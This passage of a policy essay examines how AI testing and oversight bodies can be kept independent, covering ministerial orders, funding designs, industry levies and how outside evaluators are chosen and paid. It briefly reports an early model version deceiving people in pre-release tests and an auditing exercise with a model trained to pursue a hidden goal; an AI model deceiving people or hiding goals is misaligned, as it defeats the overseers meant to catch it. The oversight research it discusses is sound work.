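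H.R. 9363, the House bill on the center, addresses that last fear by barring any government from regulating an activity on the basis of related information that a developer shares with the center. The House Science Committee's text makes no exception for emergencies. If a developer told the center about a serious danger in its own model, the Commerce Department might be unable to use that information to restrict the model. The bill should at least let the center pass evidence of imminent danger to an agency that can act on it.

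Separating the functions would be a better solution. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided it in 1974. That year, Congress also took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation so that the board could criticise the department's regulators freely. A separate AI testing body could still send its findings to the Commerce Department, which could then restrict a model but could not change or suppress the test results behind its decision. Separation would take some of the center's specialists away from the officials who use their advice, but a duty to share urgent findings would lessen this drawback.

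### Terms set by the developer

When testing is voluntary, a developer can direct the testers without giving them orders, by refusing access unless they accept its terms. These terms are mostly secret. For example, the US government does not appear to have published the full text of its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. However, a few terms that developers have imposed are public.

First, a developer can limit what testers investigate by giving them little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with about six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. Testers who get only a few days have to leave out slow tests, such as those that involve training the model further, even if the developer hasn't forbidden them.

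A developer can also ask to approve the report. When the evaluator METR published its assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required METR to let them review and approve the text. METR explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it, and said it had not accepted this condition for any other report on its website. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers still could not tell whether OpenAI had removed anything.

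Testers sometimes withhold the names of the models they test. In May 2024 the British institute published results for five models from major developers and identified them only by colours. Researchers could use the report to learn what such models could do in general, but it was of little use to a customer choosing between them or a legislator who wanted to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

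Developers publish some unfavourable findings. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so readily in tests. Anthropic released a later version. The disclosure suggests that a company can let outsiders criticise it without suffering much, but Anthropic decided what to publish.

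H.R. 9363 would leave much of this control in place. The center's director would not have to publish any evaluation, and it is unclear whether the rule requiring a developer's consent covers the center's own test results. A developer could argue that any result from an unreleased model reveals something about the model it shared. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that the center owns the findings it produces could settle the matter.

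A developer should still see a draft. Testers make mistakes, and a report might reveal a trade secret or a weakness the company has not yet fixed. The GAO sends its drafts to agencies, normally gives them up to 30 days to comment, and prints their comments with the report. An AI body could give developers ten working days to point out errors and request deletions, make the final decision itself, and mark each deletion in the published report. If an unfixed weakness is dangerous, the body could postpone that part of the report for up to 90 days and publish the rest.

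### Orders that ministers should be able to give

There is a good case for some ministerial control. An AI institute spends public money, and its scientists may prefer technically interesting problems to the ones that worry voters. Ministers are more directly accountable to the public for the institute's priorities than its scientists are. Ministers may also know things the testers do not, such as that an intelligence agency is watching a group that uses the flaw a report describes. Publishing an evaluation that explains how to get around a model's safeguards could help criminals before the developer can respond. Reno's order in 1998 protected an investigation but caused a six-month delay.

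These arguments support a power to set priorities and to delay some publications, but they do not require the orders to be secret. Canada has had a similar arrangement for its central bank since 1967. If the finance minister and the bank's governor cannot agree on monetary policy, the minister can overrule the governor, but only with a specific written directive. The government must publish the directive and put it before Parliament within 15 days. No minister appears to have issued one. Ministers will usually want a reason that can withstand criticism before they give an order that will be made public.

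A clause for an AI body could apply the same idea.

1. The minister may set the body's general priorities once a year in a published document. These may not name a developer or a model.
2. Any order about a particular developer, model or report must be in writing, give reasons and expire within 90 days. The minister may renew it only with new reasons.
3. An order may delay publication on grounds of national security or to protect a criminal investigation. It may not change a finding or stop a test.
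4. The body shall send each order to the legislature within seven days and state whether it agrees. If the reasons are secret, they go to a committee that is cleared to read them, but the body shall publish the fact that an order exists.
5. The body shall ignore unwritten orders and report them in the same way.

The ban on stopping tests is stricter than American law, whose exceptions let a department's head halt an audit completely. An audit of an intelligence operation might expose the operation, but testing a company's model in a secure laboratory would rarely carry that risk. A model that a defence ministry has adapted for secret work may be an exception, and the statute could leave such models to the ministry's own testers.

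A minister could still give an order privately by telephone and hope that the head of the body would not report it. The statute could therefore require every employee who receives an unwritten order to report it, so that the minister would need everyone who knew about the call to stay silent.

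## Budgets the overseen party cannot cut

A minister who cannot stop an inquiry can still deny an oversight body the staff to carry it out. Governments fund oversight bodies in four main ways, and under each one someone can cut off the money.

| Funding design | Example | Who can still cut the money |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the parent department's budget | CAISI, which is paid through NIST | The department, often without a vote in the legislature |
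| A separate annual appropriation (a sum the legislature votes for that body alone) | The GAO and the larger inspectors general | The legislature, or the budget office that releases the money |
| Fees on the industry | OFHEO, which regulated Fannie Mae | The largest payers, and the legislature if it must approve the spending |
| Permanent funding outside annual appropriations | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The legislature, by changing the law, or the body's own head, by not asking for the money |

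A separate appropriation would protect an AI body mainly from its parent department, since developers could still lobby the legislators who vote on the budget. Fees reduce the body's reliance on the department but make it more dependent on the companies that pay them. Permanent funding offers some protection from both the department and the companies.

### The inspectors general's own line

Since 1988, the inspectors general (IGs) at the larger federal departments and agencies, who now number 33, have each had a separate budget account. Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) explains that once Congress has approved the money, the agency can move it elsewhere only through set procedures that involve the appropriations committees. The 30 IGs at smaller agencies and commissions lack this protection because their money is part of the agency's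 account.

A separate account does nothing for an IG whose agency or president asks Congress for too little. In 2008 Congress therefore gave IGs a way to complain:

1. The IG sends a budget request to the agency's head.
2. The head sends the president a proposed figure, with any comments from the IG.
3. The president's budget must show Congress the IG's original request next to the president's figure. If the IG concludes that the lower sum would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the U.S. Code requires the president to include the IG's comments as well.

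Congress does not have to increase the budget when an IG complains. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a Senate committee investigation questioned whether the White House was consistently following the rule. An IG whom the president can dismiss has a reason not to complain that the president's figure is too low.

*Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) cites a finding that the average cabinet department's inspector general office had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024. Some of that loss probably came from the resignation offers the administration made across the government, but the inspectors general's right to complain did not prevent it.

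An AI oversight body could send its budget request to the legislature and its parent department on the same day. Legislators would then see the original figure even if the department or the White House left it out.

### The council's frozen money

Even after Congress approves money, most agencies cannot spend it until the White House budget office (OMB) releases it, a step called apportionment. This is meant to stop agencies from spending a year's money too fast, but in autumn 2025 OMB used it to shut down most of the work of the inspectors general's council.

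The federal council of inspectors general (IGs) trains auditors, arranges for IG offices to review each other's work and investigates complaints against IGs. Most of its money comes from the IG offices, which pay a share of their budgets into a fund that does not expire. Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds* reports that the council's acting chair told lawmakers the Office of Management and Budget had withheld the money "despite funds currently being available".

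Republican senators Collins and Grassley (2025), who had championed the law that created the council, wrote to OMB on 29 September asking it to explain its "policy decision". OMB had also failed to release money for the council's pandemic spending committee. Only that summer, Congress had extended the committee to 2034 and given it more money.

MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council* reports that OMB's spokesman explained the decision by saying that IGs had become "corrupt, partisan" and that some had lied to the public. FEDmanager's *White House Moves to Defund Key Oversight Office; Websites Go Dark* quotes a warning to Congress that the council would "cease our statutorily mandated functions" and furlough 25 permanent employees. The council also ran the websites of 28 IGs. Cantwell (2025), a Democratic senator, complained that the National Science Foundation's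 IG had lost its page for reporting waste and fraud.

In November OMB released nearly $4.3 million, enough to run the council until 30 January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). Cantwell took credit in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Trump Administration Restores Vital Whistleblower Resources After Pressure From Cantwell*. The Republicans' letter probably had more influence, since Susan Collins chaired the committee that writes the spending bills.

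In September 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to abolish the council and let the White House oversee IGs, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). Supporters cited a GAO report that the council often missed requirements when it investigated allegations against IGs, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*. The missed requirements are a good reason to reform the council's investigations, but not to put the White House in charge of them.

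An AI body with its own appropriation would face the same risk. Protect Democracy's *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) counts 164 appropriations in the 2026 fiscal year for which OMB released money late. The group campaigns against these practices, but its counts come from OMB's own data. It also reports that OMB delayed hundreds of millions of dollars in education research funding that expired in 2026. A statute could make an AI body's whole appropriation available on the first day of the fiscal year, without OMB's approval. A body inside Congress would not need this clause, because legislative agencies apportion their own money.

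### The House plan to halve the GAO's budget

OMB cannot cut the GAO's budget, but Congress can. In May 2025 the GAO issued its first finding that the new Trump administration had illegally withheld funds. The next month, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut the GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million.

The Senate's version kept the GAO's budget level, and so did the law that ended the government shutdown that November. The GAO had powerful defenders because it works for members of both parties. The Senate's rules also helped, since an ordinary spending bill usually needs 60 votes and neither party had that many. A new AI body would have the same procedural protection, but few legislators would have used its reports.

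### Fannie Mae and its regulator

A regulated company can also threaten its regulator's budget, as government did in the cases so far. Fannie Mae, which Congress chartered to buy home loans from lenders, tried to use the budget process against its regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). Congress had created OFHEO in 1992 to supervise Fannie Mae and a similar company, Freddie Mac.

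Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid the costs of their regulator, OFHEO. But OFHEO could collect their fees only "to the extent appropriated", according to HUD's *Congressional Justifications for 1998 Budget Estimates*, so Congress decided each year how much of the companies' money it could spend. In the 1997 fiscal year, OFHEO had about $15.5 million and 85 professional staff to supervise two very large financial companies, according to the GAO.

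OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) calls this arrangement a "key political victory" for the company. In a January 2000 memo to the chief executive, Franklin Raines, a Fannie Mae lobbyist listed "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process" among the favours to ask for. OFHEO concluded that the managers wanted the agency to depend so heavily on Fannie Mae for information and expertise that the company would in effect regulate itself.

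The lobbying intensified after OFHEO opened a special examination of the company's accounts in 2003.

- **Restricting the budget:** Fannie Mae's lobbyists helped to write a rule in a spending law that made OFHEO devote at least 60 percent of its budget to examinations and safety. The Senate bill that contained an early version also gave OFHEO $7.5 million more for its investigations, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO questions funding restrictions*. An OFHEO spokeswoman said the restriction "serves no purpose".
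- **Investigating the investigators:** The housing department's IG then had to check whether OFHEO had obeyed the 60 percent rule, and found that it had. In April 2004 the lobbyists arranged for Congress to request yet another IG investigation, this time of the special examination itself. The company's chief lobbyist admitted this under oath.
- **Withholding money:** In September 2004, around the time OFHEO published its first findings, the lobbyists worked to add language to a spending bill that would withhold $10 million until OFHEO had a new director.

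Congress dropped the condition that would have withheld the $10 million and instead passed a non-binding call to dismiss the director and his deputy. Raines had lost his job by the end of 2004, and the company later estimated that it had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion.

OFHEO's acting director announced in a press release (OFHEO, 2006) that Fannie Mae's managers had "stonewalled" the office. He was hardly neutral, since the company was OFHEO's opponent, but the evidence on lobbying comes largely from the company's own memos and emails and its lobbyist's sworn testimony.

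Several bills in 2003 and 2004 would have freed the fees of OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from Congress's annual vote, but none became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improving the Effectiveness of GSE Oversight*. Congress made this change in July 2008, when it replaced OFHEO with a stronger agency. Less than six weeks later, the government had to take control of both companies.

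OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money. But Fannie Mae lobbied most aggressively once its regulator was examining something the company wanted to hide. An AI developer that supports CAISI's funding might also change its mind if CAISI began a similar examination, and an annual budget vote would let it lobby for cuts every year.

### Permanent funding and the consumer bureau

Congress tried to avoid this problem when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, without an annual vote. Its director decides how much it reasonably needs, up to a cap that Congress originally set at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising labour costs.

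Trade groups for payday lenders argued that this violated the constitutional rule that the government may spend money only under an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the argument by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and authorise its use for stated purposes. Congress could therefore fund an AI body in the same way.

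The bureau won the case and lost much of its money anyway.

- **February 2025:** Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, became the bureau's acting head and told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. He said that it already had more than $700 million in hand.
- **July 2025:** Congress cut the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent, which reduced the most the bureau could draw that year from $823 million to about $446 million.
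- **November 2025:** The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the bureau could draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits. The Federal Reserve had been running losses since 2022, so by this reading no money was available.
- **December 2025 and January 2026:** A federal judge rejected the new reading. Vought then requested $145 million.

The July cut was part of a budget law that passed the Senate 51 to 50. Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero, but the chamber's adviser on procedure ruled that out. Congress can change permanent funding through a special procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but it normally cannot use that procedure to cut annual appropriations. Permanent funding protected the bureau from government shutdowns and yearly bargaining, but that funding was easier for a narrow majority to cut than the GAO's annual budget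 was.

Vought's refusal of the February payment shows the danger of funding a body only when its head asks for the money. An AI statute could name a fixed sum and have the Treasury transfer it every quarter without a request. It should not tie the transfer to anyone's "earnings", because lawyers may later argue about what the word means.

### What the AI bodies have to spend

None of the three main AI bodies has money that its parent institution cannot reduce.

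| Body | Budget | Staff | Main control over the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year in 2025; an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff in 2026 | Its parent department and the Treasury |
| CAISI | $10–11 million in 2026; NIST proposed $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year | Probably a few dozen | NIST, the Commerce Department, OMB and Congress |
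| European AI Office | About €46.5 million at its launch in 2024 | More than 125 in 2025, including people who promote AI | The European Commission and the EU's annual budget |

The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. CAISI's $10 million would have covered about six and a half hours of that spending. A testing body does not need to match a developer's budget, because it does not train its own models, but it does have to hire the same kind of people and rent the same kind of computers.

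The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill of June 2026, would have increased CAISI's budget about tenfold. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office lists $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, along with fees from licensed evaluators and large developers. The center could also have paid technical experts more than the civil service scale allows. The $100 million was only an authorisation, so Congress would still have had to approve the money each year.

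The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, dropped nearly all of this. It authorises no funding for the new Under Secretary and no special pay, and it gives the office only a narrow power to charge large developers for handling their disclosure statements. Without money, the office would have to borrow staff from elsewhere in the Commerce Department or rely on developers' technical advice to meet the bill's 180-day deadline for many of the rules. OFHEO's experience suggests that developers would willingly provide that advice.

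New York's amended RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office recover its running costs from large developers instead of taxpayers. But the state constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, so legislators will presumably still vote on the office's spending every year, as Congress did on OFHEO's. Legislators can also divert the fees. For years Congress kept part of what inventors paid the Patent and Trademark Office and let the government spend it on other things.

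### A levy on five developers

An overseer may go easy on a company that pays a large part of its budget. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US bank regulator, got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from one bank, Washington Mutual, according to a Senate investigation. The office was slow to act on the bank's risky lending, and the bank collapsed in 2008. American lenders could often choose their regulator by changing their charter, so a strict regulator risked losing fees.

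Suppose an AI oversight body needs $100 million a year, the sum in the Great American AI Act draft, and five developers pay in proportion to what they spend on AI. The largest, A, pays $40 million. If A leaves, the body can either keep the other four developers' fees the same or raise them to cover the missing $40 million.

| Developer | Normal year | A leaves, other bills unchanged | A leaves, others make up the difference | Share of the budget after A leaves |
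|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | – | – | – |
| B | $25 million | $25 million | $41.7 million | 42% |
| C | $15 million | $15 million | $25 million | 25% |
| D | $12 million | $12 million | $20 million | 20% |
| E | $8 million | $8 million | $13.3 million | 13% |
| Total | $100 million | $60 million | $100 million | 100% |

In both cases B's share of the budget rises from 25 to 42 percent, because B pays 25 of every 60 dollars that the remaining four companies contribute. Raising the other bills restores the budget but leaves the body slightly more dependent on B than it was on A. A merger would be worse, because if A bought B, the combined company would pay 65 percent of the budget.

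Equal bills of $20 million would limit the dependence. If one company left, each of the others would pay a quarter of the budget. But $20 million is two and a half times E's previous bill, which is hard to justify if E is a young company with a single model.

A refusal to pay is more dangerous than a departure, because the body still has to examine A. If A fought the bill for 29 months, the length of time the salt companies resisted the Federal Trade Commission's order, it would withhold about $97 million. The body would need a reserve of nearly a year's budget to get through the dispute. Otherwise its head might have to choose between laying off testers and settling with A, possibly while writing a report on A's latest model.

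Developers may well challenge supervisory fees in court. The European Union charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them under its Digital Services Act. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled them because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. But the court left the fees in place for up to a year so the Commission could correct the mistake.

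The European fee is also capped at 0.05 percent of each company's worldwide profit, so platforms that reported losses owed the Commission nothing. This loophole would matter more in AI, where some of the largest developers lose billions of dollars a year. A levy should therefore depend on what a company spends on developing AI, a measure the FRONTIER Act already uses to sort developers into tiers.

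The simplest remedy for refusals is to make the AI body's budget independent of whether companies pay the levy. The Treasury would pay the body $100 million every year and collect the levy itself. If A refused to pay, it would owe the Treasury $40 million plus interest, and the body would lose nothing. Averaging each company's spending over three years would soften the effect of a company leaving. Taxpayers would cover any shortfall in the meantime, which seems a fair price for keeping the testers' salaries out of the dispute.

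### Secure money and democratic control

Voters elect legislators partly to decide what the government spends. An overseer with guaranteed money could grow lazy, pursue its own interests or treat companies unfairly, and legislators would have lost their easiest way to correct it. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent from the consumer bureau ruling that Congress could now let an agency draw money indefinitely without requiring it to come back and justify itself.

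He seems to have overstated the danger, since Congress nearly halved the bureau's cap less than 14 months later. Legislators can always change a funding law. Multi-year funding mainly stops them from quietly threatening an overseer by adding a condition to a large spending bill just as the overseer's findings come out, which was the method Fannie Mae used.

A legislature could keep ordinary control over the AI body's budget while giving up the power to threaten it with sudden cuts. It could set the budget for five years, have public auditors examine the spending every year, and hold a hearing before each renewal. Any cut within the five years would need a separate bill and would take effect a year later, so the legislature could not use it to punish the body for a report it was about to publish. A later legislature could repeal that rule, but it would have to do so openly.

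In Britain, ministers don't decide what budget to propose for the National Audit Office, which audits government departments. The office submits its budget to a commission of MPs, which can take advice from the Treasury but decides for itself what to put before the House of Commons. The AI Security Institute could submit its budget the same way if Parliament passed a law to allow it. The institute would then have to win MPs' approval in public, but it would no longer compete for money with its parent department's other plans for AI.

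## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

An oversight body that lacks the money or staff to test every model has to rely on outside evaluators. The developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see. An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient with the developer.

### When a company hires its own examiner

Accountants have long had this conflict of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it approved. More than half of that was for work other than the audit. Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients but brought in less than 1 percent of its revenue.

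An evaluator of leading AI developers would depend much more on each client. Suppose six companies fell into the FRONTIER Act's top tier and four evaluators shared the work. Each evaluator would have one or two clients, so losing a client would cost it at least half its income from these assessments.

Competition on price can make the problem worse, because a careless audit costs less to do. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

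Refusing developers' money makes an evaluator only partly independent of them. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, does not charge developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to examine unreleased models.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

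Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
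3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors often reported false readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the required samples. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

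The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better incentives made the same firms more honest.

Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules account for some of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped those readings.

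The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped.

The old system had many of the safeguards that legislators tend to propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors and could revoke their certification for false reports, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. These rules did little good while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

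### What carries over to AI

Gujarat had about 40 audit firms, while few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. Random assignment would still stop a developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator. But if there were only three or four evaluators, the developer would soon know them all, and each could expect to work for that developer again.

A model's dangerous capabilities are harder to measure than a chimney's emissions. An engineer could check the auditor's chimney reading with the same kind of instrument, but no instrument measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Two competent teams may disagree because one wrote better prompts or had more computing time. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might run the same easy tests and miss the same dangers.

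Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth failed, having been able to talk to the model but not inspect its weights or training data.

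An oversight body could include a model with a deliberately planted flaw in an evaluator's normal workload and base part of the fee on whether the evaluator finds it. This would test the evaluator's diligence without requiring a standard measure of danger. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one, and the developer would probably have to help make the flawed model without warning the evaluator.

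Gujarat's plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. Honest evaluators would probably change developers' behaviour less in Britain, where the AI Security Institute has no power to punish anyone.

### When public bodies do the testing themselves

A government can avoid much of the conflict over fees by using its own testers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, to see when governments do this. The regimes cover fields such as aircraft, medical software, company accounts and nuclear plant cybersecurity, and include the EU's audits of large online platforms.

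An audit has three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In the industries studied, public bodies did more of this work when an accident could badly hurt third parties, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive or the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. Aviation officials took a large part in all three steps. Private auditors collected and judged the security evidence for radio devices, and the public body assessed only the auditors.

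Advanced AI has most of the features that lead governments to do their own audits. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could check security, company governance and how a model responds to ordinary prompts. As a rough estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for its share of the work.

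The study describes who audits but does not measure whether the audits work. Aviation shows why this matters. The US regulator let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of employees with this kind of authority reported potential undue pressure. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress gave the regulator the power to approve or reject the employees Boeing chose for this role.

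### Licensed evaluators in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to private evaluators. The July 2026 text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require each very large developer to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

To get a licence from the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan was adequate and that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry. Panels of experts could advise on each decision. Licensed evaluators would have to disclose their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

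The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of these grounds:

- The plan was materially misleading, or the evaluator seriously departed from it.
- A change had compromised the evaluator's independence from the industry.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- The evaluator had broken its duties under the Act.
- A model it had verified fell short of acceptable risk mitigation. The evaluator could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

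The last ground gives evaluators a strong reason to report problems. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the head of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the idea of competing evaluators "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient evaluator could keep its licence for years. The bill's standard is also vague. It treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the developer will often be the main source of information about those benefits.

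The bill also protects evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, because few insurers would cover a small firm against a billion-dollar disaster. But a careless evaluator should not get the same protection as a careful one. The bill could cap damages for negligence instead of ruling them out.

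#### Who hires, and who can fire

The developer would choose its own evaluator from the licensed ones. The bill does not specify who pays, but the developer presumably would. Large developers must also get a separate yearly audit. For that audit, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The section on IVOs has no such rules, so the Under Secretary would have to add them by regulation.

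Even with a ban on payment by results, a developer could punish an evaluator for criticism by replacing it. The bill sets no minimum contract length and does not require a developer to explain why it changed evaluators. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step but warned that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

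The bill requires the evaluator to send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot keep an unfavorable report from the government.

The table compares the July text with the four parts of the Gujarat reform.

| Gujarat reform | FRONTIER Act, July text | A stronger rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer chooses from the licensed evaluators | A public body draws from those with the right skills and no conflict |
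| Flat fee from a central pool | No rule on who pays an IVO or how much | A levy on developers pays for each assessment at a fixed rate |
| Surprise repeat readings | The Under Secretary may order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" findings | A different team repeats a random fifth of the work |
| Pay linked to accuracy | Loss of licence after a serious failure | A bonus for finding planted flaws |

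#### The GAO's yearly review

The GAO would report every year on the market for evaluators. It would count the licensed evaluators, judge whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to new entrants and assess how independent they were from the AI industry. It would also tell Congress what changes it recommended.

A yearly review by the GAO, which is outside the Commerce Department, could reveal a pattern that no single report would, such as developers repeatedly dropping their toughest evaluators. But the bill's section on the review does not expressly give the GAO the right to see an evaluator's contracts or accounts. The bill should add that right, because the GAO can subpoena a private firm's records only if the GAO already has a legal right to see them.

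Much would also depend on the people who issue the licences. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online critique, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

### Letting a public body assign evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Companies that opt in would fund the system through fees. This would bring AI closer to the Gujarat model, except that participation was compulsory for Gujarat's plants. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out of a voluntary scheme, so the fees and the assignments should be compulsory for the largest companies.

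The proposal is partly a response to *Slaughter*, which made it harder for Congress to protect federal regulators from the president. Private auditors would be somewhat independent of politics, but officials at the clearinghouse would still answer to the president, who could press them to send a friendly evaluator to one developer and a hostile one to another. Assigning evaluators by random draw under published rules would make this harder.

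Congress has considered a similar idea for credit rating agencies. Banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the problem first and then create such a system unless it found a better alternative. The commission published its study in 2012 but never set up the board.

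The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could avoid that outcome by requiring in the bill that evaluators be assigned to developers rather than hired by them. Their November revision would already guarantee evaluators a continuing presence inside developers. That access would help an assigned evaluator more than a hired one, because the developer could not replace an assigned evaluator or limit what it saw. Trahan released her summary before the full text was available, according to Targeted News Service.

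A developer should be able to object to an assigned evaluator that works for a competitor, has poor security or lacks the right skills. The public body could rule on the objection within ten days and draw another name if it agreed. Assignments might last three years, long enough for an evaluator to learn how a company works. Only the public body should be able to end an assignment early.

### Expertise as a route to capture

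A developer can influence an overseer without paying it anything. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of capture in American AI policy. Fifteen said companies shaped which issues policymakers considered, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten pointed to influence over academic research, nine to control of information, and seven to the industry's prestige. The experts worried most that this would produce weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily.

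The interviews show how people close to the policy process think influence works, but not how often influence changed a decision. With only 17 people interviewed, the exact counts don't mean much.

Control of information matters even when everyone is honest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do, and counts this against creating a central AI regulator. But a private evaluator also knows less than the developer and, if the developer pays it, has a financial reason to defer. The argument better supports having governments train their own experts.

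Evaluators can also depend on developers for the tests themselves. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had promised Epoch verbally that it would not train on them, and Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement. The score may have been fair, but outsiders had to trust OpenAI that it was.

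The FRONTIER Act would give developers some control of this kind, because the yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework, including risk thresholds it had set for itself. A developer could pass more easily by promising less. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit this, and for the very largest developers an IVO would also judge whether the framework was good enough.

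### Moving between overseer and developer

People move between the AI institutes and the developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving government. Collin Burns briefly moved the other way in 2026. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, who set up that institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He agreed not to lobby the government for them and said he would give the money to charity.

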